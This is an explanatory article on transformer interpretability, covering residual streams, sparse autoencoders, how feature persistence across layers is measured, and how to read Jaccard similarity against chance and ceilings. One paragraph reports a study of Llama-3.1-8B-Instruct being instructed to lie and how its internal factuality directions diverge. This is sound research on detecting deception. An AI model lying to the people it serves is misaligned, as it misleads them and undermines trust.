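# Feature persistence across the layers of a transformer, and how to read Jaccard similarity and other overlap measures

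## Residual streams, sparse autoencoders and the features they find

Feature persistence is the extent to which something a neural network represents at one layer is still present at a later one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computation, study it mostly in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They usually break the model's internal state at each layer into a short list of active components and compare the lists. One common score is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components that two lists share divided by the number that appear on at least one of them. How to read this score depends on how a transformer carries information from layer to layer and on the tool that produces the lists, a small second network called a sparse autoencoder.

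### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with one vector for each token, its embedding. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which applies the same nonlinear function at every position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector at its position. Each computes an output of its own and adds it:

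next state = current state + attention output + MLP output

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks. The layer adds the attention output first, and the MLP block then works on the result (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026, *MoRFI*). Each block takes as input a normalised copy of the vector, rescaled to a standard size, but adds its output to the unnormalised vector.

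Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. Applying the update repeatedly gives a sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write out in full in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The state after any layer equals the embedding plus every block output up to that point, so after twenty layers it is a sum of forty-one terms.

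This makes copying the default. Whatever a block adds at layer 3 is still a term of the sum at layer 30, and Elhage and colleagues write that information persists "unless another layer actively deletes it". To delete a vector $v$, a later block has to output $-v$. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in some MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, so that the neuron detects a component and adds its negative. They warned that such neurons might delete only in certain cases. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes firmer evidence from a small transformer, in which several attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) remove information that a first-layer head had added. Layers also use the information that persists. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that blocks write features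 into small subspaces of the stream, and later layers read them from there.

A layer can copy everything it receives and still add a great deal. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures what each layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B adds, by subtracting the current state from the next one, and compares this contribution with the stream. One of its measures is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and negative for two that oppose each other. The cosine similarity between a layer's contribution and the stream changes abruptly about halfway through the network, so even within one model there may be no single description of what a layer does to its input.

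### A growing vector

As layers add to the residual stream, its norm (the length of the vector) grows with depth in most models that researchers have measured. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that the norm in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. They also found that the norm falls in some models from the research group EleutherAI. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives total growth, over the layers it analysed, of 4.3 times in GPT-2 small, 4.4 times in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 times in Gemma-2-2B.

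*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives part of the reason, which is geometric. If each of $L$ layers adds an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is $L$, so its length is about $\sqrt{L}$. The next layer has to produce an output of about that size to have a comparable weight in the total, so later layers need larger outputs. Heimersheim and Turner guess at a second reason, which is that cancelling an old component $v$ is harder than outweighing it with larger new ones, because each block receives only the normalised vector and so lacks the scale it would need to write exactly $-v$.

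A component that no later block changes keeps its length, but it makes up a smaller share of the residual stream as the stream grows. In GPT2-XL, its share at layer 41 is about a fifth of its share at layer 5. Each block works on the normalised stream, so a feature that is carried forward unchanged still reaches later blocks as a weaker input.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The individual entries of the residual stream are of little use as units of analysis. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so no axis is special. Single neurons inside the MLP blocks are a more natural choice, but they often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving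 them directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues caution that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with several meanings can also arise without superposition.

If the hypothesis is roughly right, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, and the task is to find the stock. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train for this purpose on activations that they have recorded from the model. It has two halves, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write as

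$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, in the first line, turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$, most of whose entries are zero. Each entry is a latent, and its value is the latent's activation. The decoder, in the second line, rebuilds the vector. Each latent has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its decoder direction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant. Together, the latents form the dictionary. Training brings the reconstruction closer to the original while keeping the number of active latents low. Dictionaries can be very large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4.

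The function $\sigma$ decides which latents count as active, and three versions are in common use.

- ReLU sets every negative value to zero and leaves the positive ones as they are.
- TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the number of active latents is fixed in advance.
- JumpReLU keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and sets it to zero otherwise.

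A toy case with two dimensions and four latents makes the arithmetic concrete. Let the decoder directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$, $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_4 = (-0.8, 0.6)$, with no constant term. The vector to rebuild is $x = (2.2, 1.6)$. Suppose that the encoder, before $\sigma$, gives the four latents the values 1.0, 0.3, 2.0 and −0.8. TopK with $K = 2$ keeps latents 1 and 3, and so does JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5. The reconstruction is

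$$1.0 \times (1, 0) + 2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)$$

which is exact. The active set, meaning the latents with non-zero activation on this input, is {1, 3}.

ReLU would also leave latent 2 on, at 0.3, and give the reconstruction (2.2, 1.9). Lowering every encoder bias by 0.3 would switch latent 2 off, but it would also cut the other two to 0.7 and 1.7 and give (1.72, 1.36). Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore argue for a threshold, which removes the false positive without shrinking the true activations. The active sets compared across layers thus depend partly on a rule that the SAE's designers chose.

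Real reconstructions are never this exact. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They also rescale every input vector to length 1 before passing it to the SAE. This hides the growth of the stream and makes a copied component smaller in the input to a later layer's SAE than in the input to an earlier one's.

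### Latents and features

A latent is a numbered entry in a trained dictionary. A feature is a property that the model represents, whether or not any latent captures it. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) make this distinction in a footnote to *Beyond a Bag of Features*, defining a feature as a true concept that the model operates on and a latent as a learned direction that may encode one.

Much of the literature does not distinguish features from latents. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, calls the units of the SAE's hidden layer "features", as do Rajamanoharan and colleagues, while Gao and colleagues mostly call them "latents". Barez and colleagues use "feature" in both senses. Early in their survey, it means a geometric structure in the model's activations that predicts a concept and causally matters to it. A few sections later, it means an entry of an SAE. Strictly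 speaking, most published statements that some share of features persists between layers are about latents.

In practice, latents and features don't always match. Some latents correspond to no feature. Gao and colleagues found that without countermeasures, up to 90% of an SAE's latents could be dead, meaning they never activated in 10 million tokens. With countermeasures, 7% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead. A latent can also miss the feature it seems to stand for. In feature absorption, a latent for something general fails to fire because a more specific latent has taken over its direction. A researcher who looked only at the general latent would conclude that the feature had vanished from that input, even though the model's activation still contained it.

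### One dictionary per layer

Researchers normally train each SAE on activations from one place in the model. Gao and colleagues used layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the residual stream after layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, and trained further SAEs on the attention and MLP outputs at those layers. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained a separate SAE for every layer and sub-layer of two Gemma 2 models. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) describes the same practice outside language, with TopK SAEs trained independently at ten points in a model of patient records.

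When each layer has its own dictionary, persistence can't be measured by checking whether the same latent stays active, as it could if one dictionary served the whole model. The numbering is arbitrary, so latent 512 at one layer has no connection with latent 512 at the next. Even a second training run on the same layer would find a somewhat different set of latents. Two dictionaries can also describe the same vector using no directions in common. In the toy case above, latents 1 and 3 together rebuilt (2.2, 1.6). An SAE that had learned the direction (0.81, 0.59) would rebuild the same vector, up to rounding, with one latent at an activation of 2.72.

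Dictionaries also differ in quality. On one of the datasets, the clinical model's SAE at the input captured practically all of the variation in the activations, while the SAE at layer 6 captured 84.8% and the SAE at the last layer 86.0%. A feature may therefore be missing from a dictionary because the SAE failed to learn it. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) compares independently trained SAEs in image models, which works only if both SAEs have learned the feature. The study therefore adds a second comparison, which applies a single SAE to every layer.

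Researchers have nonetheless looked for the same features across layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matches latents in successive layers, such as the 19th and 20th. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tests whether latents that keep their direction from layer 5 to layer 6 also keep their meaning, by scoring how similar the machine-written explanations of the two latents are. The most strongly matched pairs had an average similarity of 0.682, and the most weakly matched 0.157. This is encouraging, but most of the strong pairs were latents for a single name, such as "Cruz" or "Matt", which is probably about the easiest thing for a layer to pass on. However, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that two latents can have identical directions and completely uncorrelated activations, or the reverse, even when the SAEs reconstruct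 their inputs exactly.

It is harder than it sounds to tell whether the next layer holds the same features. The residual update gives a reason to expect that it mostly does, yet the overlap between two layers' feature lists is sometimes low. A low overlap could mean that the layer in between transformed the representation instead of copying it, or only that the two dictionaries represent much the same vector with different features.

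## Five things "the feature persists" can mean

Whether a feature persists across layers depends on what counts as the same feature. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, followed a feature for panic through layers 0 to 5 of GPT-2 small. The latents' activations had a correlation of at least 0.96 from each layer to the next, but the machine-written explanations changed from "terms related to panic and anxiety" to instances of the word "panic", and later to "a sense of urgency or crisis". The feature therefore persisted through all six layers if we identify it by its activations, but not if we identify it by its explanation.

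Researchers use at least five standards for saying that a feature persists across layers: it keeps the same direction, it fires on the same tokens, it means the same thing to a human reader, it carries the same recoverable information, or later layers use it in the same way.

### Definitions and their usual measures

A latent at an earlier layer $\ell$ has activation $f(x)$ on input $x$ and unit decoder direction $d$. A latent at a later layer $m$ has activation $g(x)$ and unit decoder direction $u$. The residual-stream vectors at the same token position are $h_\ell(x)$ and $h_m(x)$.

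A feature persists in direction if $d \cdot u$, the cosine between the two decoder directions, is close to 1. Researchers can compute this decoder cosine from the SAE weights without running the model. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that a high cosine does not establish that two latents are active on the same tokens or that one affects the other. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a latent in a deliberately degraded SAE had a cosine of 0.92 with its target feature but never activated for it. Decoder cosine also compares only the directions along which latents write. In image models, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) finds separate directions for writing a concept and for reading it.

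A stricter test of direction runs one layer's SAE, unchanged, on other layers. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) does this with an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The SAE left 14% of the variance unexplained at its own layer, 30% at layer 7, 25% at layer 9 and 77% at layer 4. At layer 10 it left 138%, which is worse than always predicting the average activation vector. Changes in the activation vectors' length or average also increase the error, so these numbers overstate how far the directions moved.

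A feature persists in firing if the two latents are active on the same tokens and, in a stronger version, to the same degree. The measure is activation correlation, which *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* defines as

$$\rho = \frac{E[f g]}{\sqrt{E[f^2]\,E[g^2]}}$$

where $E$ is the average over inputs. Balcells and colleagues use the ordinary Pearson correlation, which first subtracts each latent's mean. Firing can change even when the direction can't. When the layer-8 SAE ran on layer 10, one of its latents went from firing on 1–3% of tokens to firing on 84–99%. The reverse also happens. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained one dictionary on all the layers of an 18-layer model, so that each latent had a single activation but a separate direction at every layer. Most directions were much more stable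 than chance would predict, yet they drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong.

For meaning to persist, a person who read the text on which each latent fires would have to describe both latents in the same way. This is usually measured by comparing machine-written explanations, so the result also depends on the model that wrote them. Balcells and colleagues used descriptions that GPT-3.5 had written from each latent's most activating tokens, and they caught some wrong ones because closely correlated neighbours had unrelated descriptions. The apparent shift from panic to urgency may therefore come from how the latents were labelled.

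A feature persists as information if a fixed linear readout of the later vector still recovers it, so that for some vector $w$ and constant $b$

$$w \cdot h_m(x) + b \approx f(x)$$

The measure is the $R^2$ of a linear regression, the share of the variance in $f$ that the readout accounts for on new inputs. The readout must be linear because an unrestricted function could recover the feature from any vector that still determined it, however complicated the encoding.

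Most published regressions between layers run in the other direction and predict the later vector from the earlier one. They measure how much of the later vector was carried over, not how much of the earlier vector survived. If a layer deletes half of its input and leaves the rest alone, the earlier vector predicts the later one perfectly, even though half the information is gone. A layer that keeps all of its input but adds a lot of new material scores poorly.

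Persistence of use concerns what later layers do with the feature, and researchers test it by ablation. They subtract $f(x)\,d$ from the stream at layer $\ell$, run the rest of the model and record the change in its output scores, then do the same with $g(x)\,u$ at layer $m$. The use is the same if the two changes agree across inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares latents this way between separately trained SAEs of an image model.

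Suppose, as a simplification, that everything after the ablation is linear, with matrices $J_\ell$ and $J_m$ carrying a change at each layer to the output. The similarity of the two effects is then

$$\rho \times \cos(J_\ell d,\; J_m u)$$

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* derives this for two SAEs at one location, where the matrices are equal, but the same algebra works with two different matrices. Latents that never fire together therefore can't have the same use, but latents at right angles can, if the matrices map their directions to the same output. Real models are not linear, so this is only a guide. In the audit that included the degraded SAE, decoder cosine correlated at 0.657 with the logarithm of how specifically an ablation affected its target, so a better geometric match usually meant a better causal match, with some large exceptions.

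### Five hard cases

In each case below, the feature persists in some senses but not in others. The table compares the feature before and after the event, and its last row gives the usual measure for each sense.

| Case | Direction | Firing | Meaning | Information | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction rotates | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if later layers read the new direction |
| A general feature splits into two specific ones | Roughly | Only for the two together | Narrower | Yes | Only if later layers treat both alike |
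| One block erases the feature and a later one writes it again | Yes, except in the gap | Yes, except in the gap | Yes, except in the gap | Yes, but perhaps not linearly in the gap | Not by layers in the gap |
| The stream carries the feature but no later layer reads it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The sign reverses | No (cosine −1) | Yes, through a different latent | Same topic, opposite value | Yes | Reversed, unless later layers adjust |
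| *Usual measure* | Decoder cosine | Activation correlation | Explanation similarity | Regression | Ablation |

A feature's direction commonly rotates across layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) defines a concept's direction at each layer as the difference between the average activations of examples with and without the concept. The cosine between a concept's directions at the start and end of the layers where it takes shape averaged only 0.285. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the directions of different traits rotate together, so the angle between two traits' directions at the same layer is more informative than the angle between one trait's directions at two layers.

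An SAE can fail on rotated activations even when the rotation doesn't harm the model. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), an SAE from one transformer reconstructed the activations of another, trained from a different random seed, worse than a constant guess. After a single fitted rotation of the activations, the same SAE explained 97.6% to 99.0% of the variance. The paper compares training runs, not layers, but a shared rotation between two layers would have the same effect.

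Any rule that looks for a single successor fails when a latent splits. Suppose two later latents divide a general latent's tokens between them and fire just as strongly as it did. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* shows that the general latent's activation similarity with each later latent is the square root of that latent's share of the general latent's squared activation. With an even split, both similarities are 0.71, below a threshold of 0.95, even though the two activations add up exactly to the original. Balcells and colleagues found what looks like a real example in GPT-2 small. A layer-2 latent fires on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related latent in layer 4 fires only on the court cases.

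It is hard to tell whether the split comes from the model or the SAE. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a latent for San Francisco in a dictionary of one million latents. It is replaced by two latents in a dictionary of four million and by eleven in one of 34 million. The dictionaries in the "evidence" example are all the same size, so size can't explain that split, but the randomness of SAE training might.

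When one block erases a feature and a later block writes it again, whether the feature seems to persist depends on which layers the researcher compares. Layers before the erasure and after the rewriting match by every standard, and only a measurement between those two points would show that the feature was missing. If the later block is an attention block, it can fetch the information from another token position. An MLP block can only recompute it from the vector at its own position, which means the information was never fully removed from that position, even if no linear readout could have recovered it.

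A feature that the stream carries but no later layer reads passes every test except ablation. If the layers between $\ell$ and $m$ read it but those after $m$ don't, ablating it changes the output at $\ell$ but not at $m$. If no layer reads it, both effects are zero, so there are no effects to compare. In practice the effect is rarely exactly zero, because removing any component changes the vector's length and so the scale at which the next block receives the other components.

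In the last case, a block might add $-2f(x)\,d$ to a stream that contains $f(x)\,d$, leaving $-f(x)\,d$. A linear readout works as well as before once its sign is flipped. An SAE needs a second latent for the reversed feature because latents can't have negative activations, so the original latent drops out of the active set and a new one appears.

Something close to this happens when a model lies on instruction. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they took the difference between the model's average activations on true and false statements as the direction of factuality. The honest and lying directions were roughly parallel in the earlier layers, at right angles in the middle layers, and nearly opposite in the later layers. The study compares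 two prompts rather than two layers, but for the angle between the directions to change this much, at least one of them must have changed across layers.

### Predicting a later layer from an earlier one

Linear regression can find information that has changed direction. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) estimated a later layer's vector from an earlier one in two ways, by using the earlier vector unchanged and by passing it through a fitted linear map. It tested every pair of layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and in BERT, an older 24-layer model that fills in masked words. The fitted map gave better estimates throughout. In BERT, the unchanged vector failed completely between most layers.

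Part of that gap in GPT-2 may come from a change in the vectors' length. If the stream's vectors averaged zero and grew fivefold without changing direction, the unchanged vector would score an $R^2$ of only 0.36. A second comparison avoids this problem by using only the ranking of the tokens that each estimate predicts. In GPT-2, the fitted map found the model's own top prediction more often than the unchanged vector did, by more than 20% at every layer up to the 44th. Over BERT's first ten layers, the map's precision was between 8% and 52%, while the unchanged vector's was close to zero. A linear map could therefore recover information about the prediction from layers where reading along the final layer's directions would have found almost none.

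Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, scored the same kind of regression feature by feature in Gemma 2 2B. They predicted the whole later vector, then compared the true and predicted values along the decoder directions of selected latents. Predictions of layer 10 from one or four layers earlier gave many latents an $R^2$ above 0.95. The scores mostly fell with distance and were lower in later layers. They estimated that the linear carry-over occupied about 2,198 of the stream's 2,304 dimensions across one layer and 1,291 across ten. These results probably overstate how well the typical latent is predicted, since they tested only the roughly 5% of latents they judged high-quality, and only on tokens where those latents fired. They also note that the map can't distinguish a feature carried forward from one the model built as a linear combination of earlier features.

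A good linear fit is partly due to the residual connection. When *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) subtracts the earlier vector, leaving only the layer's own contribution, the relationship becomes much less linear. The linear part can also include reshaping, which changes lengths and angles, as well as rotation. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) separates the two and finds three to five times as much reshaping at the first layer as at any later one.

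Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, use the carry-over to change what an SAE learns. For two selected layers they fit an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant, on 500,000 tokens and keep what it fails to predict:

$$r(x) = h_m(x) - \big(A\,h_\ell(x) + c\big)$$

They then train the later layer's SAE on $r$ instead of $h_m$. To rebuild the original activation, they add the SAE's output to the prediction from the earlier layer's reconstruction. In Pythia-1.4B they used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 and predicted each from the one before. In Gemma-2-9B they used every fourth, sixth or eighth layer between 2 and 26. They plot the $R^2$ of these regressions and describe it as "a large fraction" of the later layer's variance. In Gemma, $R^2$ falls as the layers get further apart.

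The later dictionary represents what the affine map can't predict from the same token position. This includes the nonlinear part of what the MLP blocks compute and much of what attention brings in from other tokens. On Pythia, the new SAEs explained 69.6% to 83.2% of the variance in this remainder, depending on how many latents could be active at once. With the affine prediction added back, they explained 78.0% to 86.4% of the variance in the original activations, compared with 82.3% to 90.2% for ordinary SAEs. The new SAEs' decoder directions also duplicated one another less.

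The remainder omits some of what the layers transformed. A rotation, a deletion or a reversed sign can be linear, in which case the map $A$ absorbs it along with plain copying. Copied features mostly disappear from the later dictionary's training data, so comparing that dictionary with an earlier layer's ordinary one could give a low overlap even if the model had copied nearly everything.

The new SAEs often preserved more of the model's behaviour despite explaining less variance, so variance explained is evidently a poor guide to what later layers use. When Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at all the selected Gemma layers at once with the new SAEs' reconstructions, prediction loss rose by 0.743 to 1.093, compared with 1.591 to 2.371 for ordinary SAEs. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better on this test when very few latents could be active.

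It can also be a poor guide to how many features carry over. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, a smaller relative of the model above, a single direction holds 5% of the variance at the embedding but more than 90% from layer 3 to layer 7. A regression that predicted only that direction correctly could score an $R^2$ above 0.9 on those layers while missing every other feature. For the same reason, *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) reports the median $R^2$ over individual output coordinates alongside the total. Scoring each latent separately, as Szablewski and Masiak do, is a similar safeguard.

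## Jaccard similarity: definition, chance level and ceiling

Cosines, correlations and regressions score one pair of latents or one vector at a time. Many comparisons between layers ask a cruder question, which is how many members two sets have in common. The usual answer is the Jaccard similarity, the intersection of the two sets over their union. For sets $A$ and $B$ with $a$ and $b$ members, of which they share $s$,

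$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{s}{a+b-s}$$

Jaccard similarity is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Some fields call it the Tanimoto coefficient or intersection over union.

In the toy case from the first section, a TopK encoder gave the active set {1, 3} and a ReLU encoder gave {1, 2, 3}. These sets have a Jaccard similarity of 2/3, even though both describe the same vector. Whether a score counts as low therefore depends on how the sets were produced, how large they are and what unrelated sets would score.

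### What the sets contain

Researchers apply the formula to at least four kinds of set, and not all of them have members that exist at both layers.

| Sets compared | Members | Comparable across layers without matching? |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on one input | Latent numbers | Only if the layers share a dictionary |
| Inputs on which each of two latents fires | Tokens | Yes |
| Entries of two dictionaries | Latents, paired by a matching rule | No |
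| Nearest neighbours of one data point | Other data points | Yes |

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) records which of 16,384 latents are active (the active set) on the last token of each of 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, at every layer of Google's Gemma-3-27B. The active sets for the same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic script had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.73. For an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which share only their meaning, the average was 0.39.

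Each of these scores compares two sentences at the same layer, so both active sets come from the same dictionary. The same calculation fails when comparing one sentence across two layers whose dictionaries were trained separately, because the numbering of latents is arbitrary in each dictionary. The score would be close to chance even if the second layer had copied its whole input.

Tokens don't have this problem, since the 500th token of a text is the same token at every layer. Balcells and colleagues computed the Jaccard similarity of firing sets for every pair of latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small, using 10 million tokens. They counted a latent as active only when its activation reached at least 20% of its maximum, because the maxima varied widely between latents. Karne counts any activation above zero, so the same two latents can score differently under the two rules.

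To compare two whole dictionaries, a researcher first needs a rule that pairs their latents. If each dictionary has $n$ latents and the rule finds $m$ one-to-one matches, the Jaccard similarity is $m/(2n-m)$. A match rate $m/n$ of 40% therefore gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.25.

### Nearest neighbours in large transformers

Nearest neighbours need neither a dictionary nor a matching rule. The researcher runs a dataset through the model, represents each item by one vector per layer, and lists the $k$ items closest to it at each layer. Neighbourhood overlap is the average share of the list that two layers have in common. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, write it as

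$$\chi_k^{l,m} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} A^{l}_{ij}\,A^{m}_{ij}$$

where $N$ is the number of items and $A^{l}_{ij}$ is 1 if item $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ at layer $l$, and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only for neighbours at both layers.

They measured the overlap between neighbours in consecutive layers in two families of transformers: ESM-2, which models protein sequences, and Image GPT, which generates images pixel by pixel. They averaged the activations over all positions, so each item was a whole protein or a whole image. In ESM-2, the overlap stayed at about 0.5 through the first 40% of the layers, which means that each layer replaced about half of a typical protein's neighbours. It rose above 0.9 in the long middle stretch of the larger models. In Image GPT, the overlap rose more gradually, from about 0.7 to about 0.9. In both families,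 it fell in the last layers.

Neighbourhood overlap divides the number of shared neighbours by $k$, not by the size of the union, so it is generally higher than the Jaccard similarity of the same lists. For a single item, overlaps of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 correspond to Jaccard similarities of 0.33, 0.54 and 0.82. All of these are far above chance. With the 90,000 images and 30 neighbours that Valeriani and colleagues used for Image GPT, two random lists would share 0.03% of their members on average.

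The overlap depends on distances between items, so rotating all the vectors leaves it at exactly 1, even though every feature's direction changes. It can also fall when a layer copies everything but adds enough new material to change which items are close together. In ESM-2, there is separate evidence that the early layers computed something new. Valeriani and colleagues used the same formula to measure the share of a protein's neighbours that were distant evolutionary relatives. This share rose from zero at the embedding to about 0.8 in the middle layers, mostly where the overlap between consecutive layers was lowest, then fell to 0.4 at the last hidden layer.

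The amount of change per layer also depends on the model's depth and architecture. Overlap was lower in the shallower models, which have fewer layers in which to transform the input. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, found that neighbours changed most in a few layers close to the output of a convolutional image classifier, but changed more gradually in a Vision Transformer. Valeriani and colleagues had only preliminary results for language models, and these concerned other measures.

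### What the sizes of the sets do to the score

When two sets have the same size $k$ and share $s$ members,

$$J = \frac{s}{2k-s}$$

Two sets of equal size that share half their members have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33, not 0.5, because replacing a shared member removes one item from the intersection and also adds one to the union. The sets have to share two thirds of their members to reach 0.5, and 90% to reach 0.82.

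Solving the formula for the share in common gives $2J/(1+J)$, also known as the Dice coefficient. Karne's Jaccard similarity of 0.39 for sentences with the same meaning therefore means that they share about 56% of their active latents. Reading 0.39 as the share in common would wrongly suggest that most of the latents had changed.

The chance level for sets of this kind is very low. If we draw two sets of 32 latents at random from a dictionary of 16,384, each latent in the first set has a 1 in 512 chance (32/16,384) of being in the second. The sets therefore share about 0.06 latents on average (32/512), and their expected Jaccard similarity is about 0.001. About 94% of pairs share no latents. The expected similarity is the same when we compare latents by index number across two separately trained dictionaries of this size, with 32 active latents in each.

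Unequal sizes impose a ceiling. The intersection can't be larger than the smaller set, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one, so

$$J \le \frac{\min(a,b)}{\max(a,b)}$$

Sets of 20 and 100 elements cannot have a Jaccard similarity above 0.2, even when the larger contains the smaller. TopK SAEs with the same $K$ avoid this limit for active sets because both sets have the same size. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the number of active latents varies between inputs and layers, so a layer that activated additional latents would lower the score even if all the earlier ones stayed active. Firing sets vary far more in size, since some latents fire on a handful of tokens and others on most of them.

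### Chance for two latents that fire at different rates

Ecologists faced the same problem when comparing where species occur. In *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) asked how much two species' ranges should overlap if the species occurred independently. The result also applies to latents and tokens, with latents in place of species and tokens in place of islands.

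Let two latents fire independently on fractions $p$ and $q$ of the tokens. Both fire on a fraction $pq$, and at least one fires on $p+q-pq$. Among the tokens where at least one fires, the expected share where both do is

$$E[J] = \frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

The table gives this value for several pairs of firing rates, along with the lowest and highest scores that the rates allow.

| Firing rates | Lowest possible | Chance | Highest possible |
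|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 1% | 0 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 10% and 10% | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 50% and 1% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.33 is thus strong evidence of a connection between two latents if each fires on 1% of tokens, but no evidence if each fires on half of them. For two latents that each fire on 90% of tokens, even 0.8 is slightly below chance. Such latents occur, for example, when the layer-8 SAE of GPT-2 small runs on layer 10.

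Chung and colleagues propose subtracting the chance level, which gives a centred Jaccard similarity. It is zero for independent latents, positive for latents that fire together more often than chance, and negative for those that fire together less often. Centring corrects for the chance level but not for the ceiling, so the pair in the table's last row could still score no more than 0.01.

They also provide a test of whether the centred score differs from zero. Interpretability researchers use so many tokens that even a very small difference can pass this test. On 10 million tokens, the score for two independent latents with firing rates of 1% would have a standard error of about 0.00016. A score of 0.006 would lie six standard errors above the chance level of 0.005, but the two latents would still overlap very little. The calculation also treats tokens as independent, although neighbouring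 words in a text are not.

Rare latents have the opposite problem. A high score between two latents that each fired only a few times may be a coincidence, and a search through thousands of candidates will turn up some of these. Even with 10 million tokens, Balcells and colleagues found that 86% of the latent pairs from layers 4 and 5 fired together ten times or fewer. With 2 million tokens, the figure was at least 96%.

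### Containment

A single symmetric number can't distinguish a feature that has narrowed from one that has been partly replaced. Containment can, because it divides the intersection by the size of one set at a time. If an earlier latent fires on $a$ tokens, a later one on $b$ and both on $s$, the two directions are

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{s}{a} \qquad\qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{s}{b}$$

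The names "sufficiency" and "necessity" come from Balcells and colleagues. Sufficiency is how often the later latent fires when the earlier one does, and necessity is how often the earlier latent fires when the later one does. Both are conditional frequencies, so a necessity of 1 doesn't show that the earlier latent causes the later one to fire.

The two determine the Jaccard similarity through

$$\frac{1}{J} = \frac{1}{\text{sufficiency}} + \frac{1}{\text{necessity}} - 1$$

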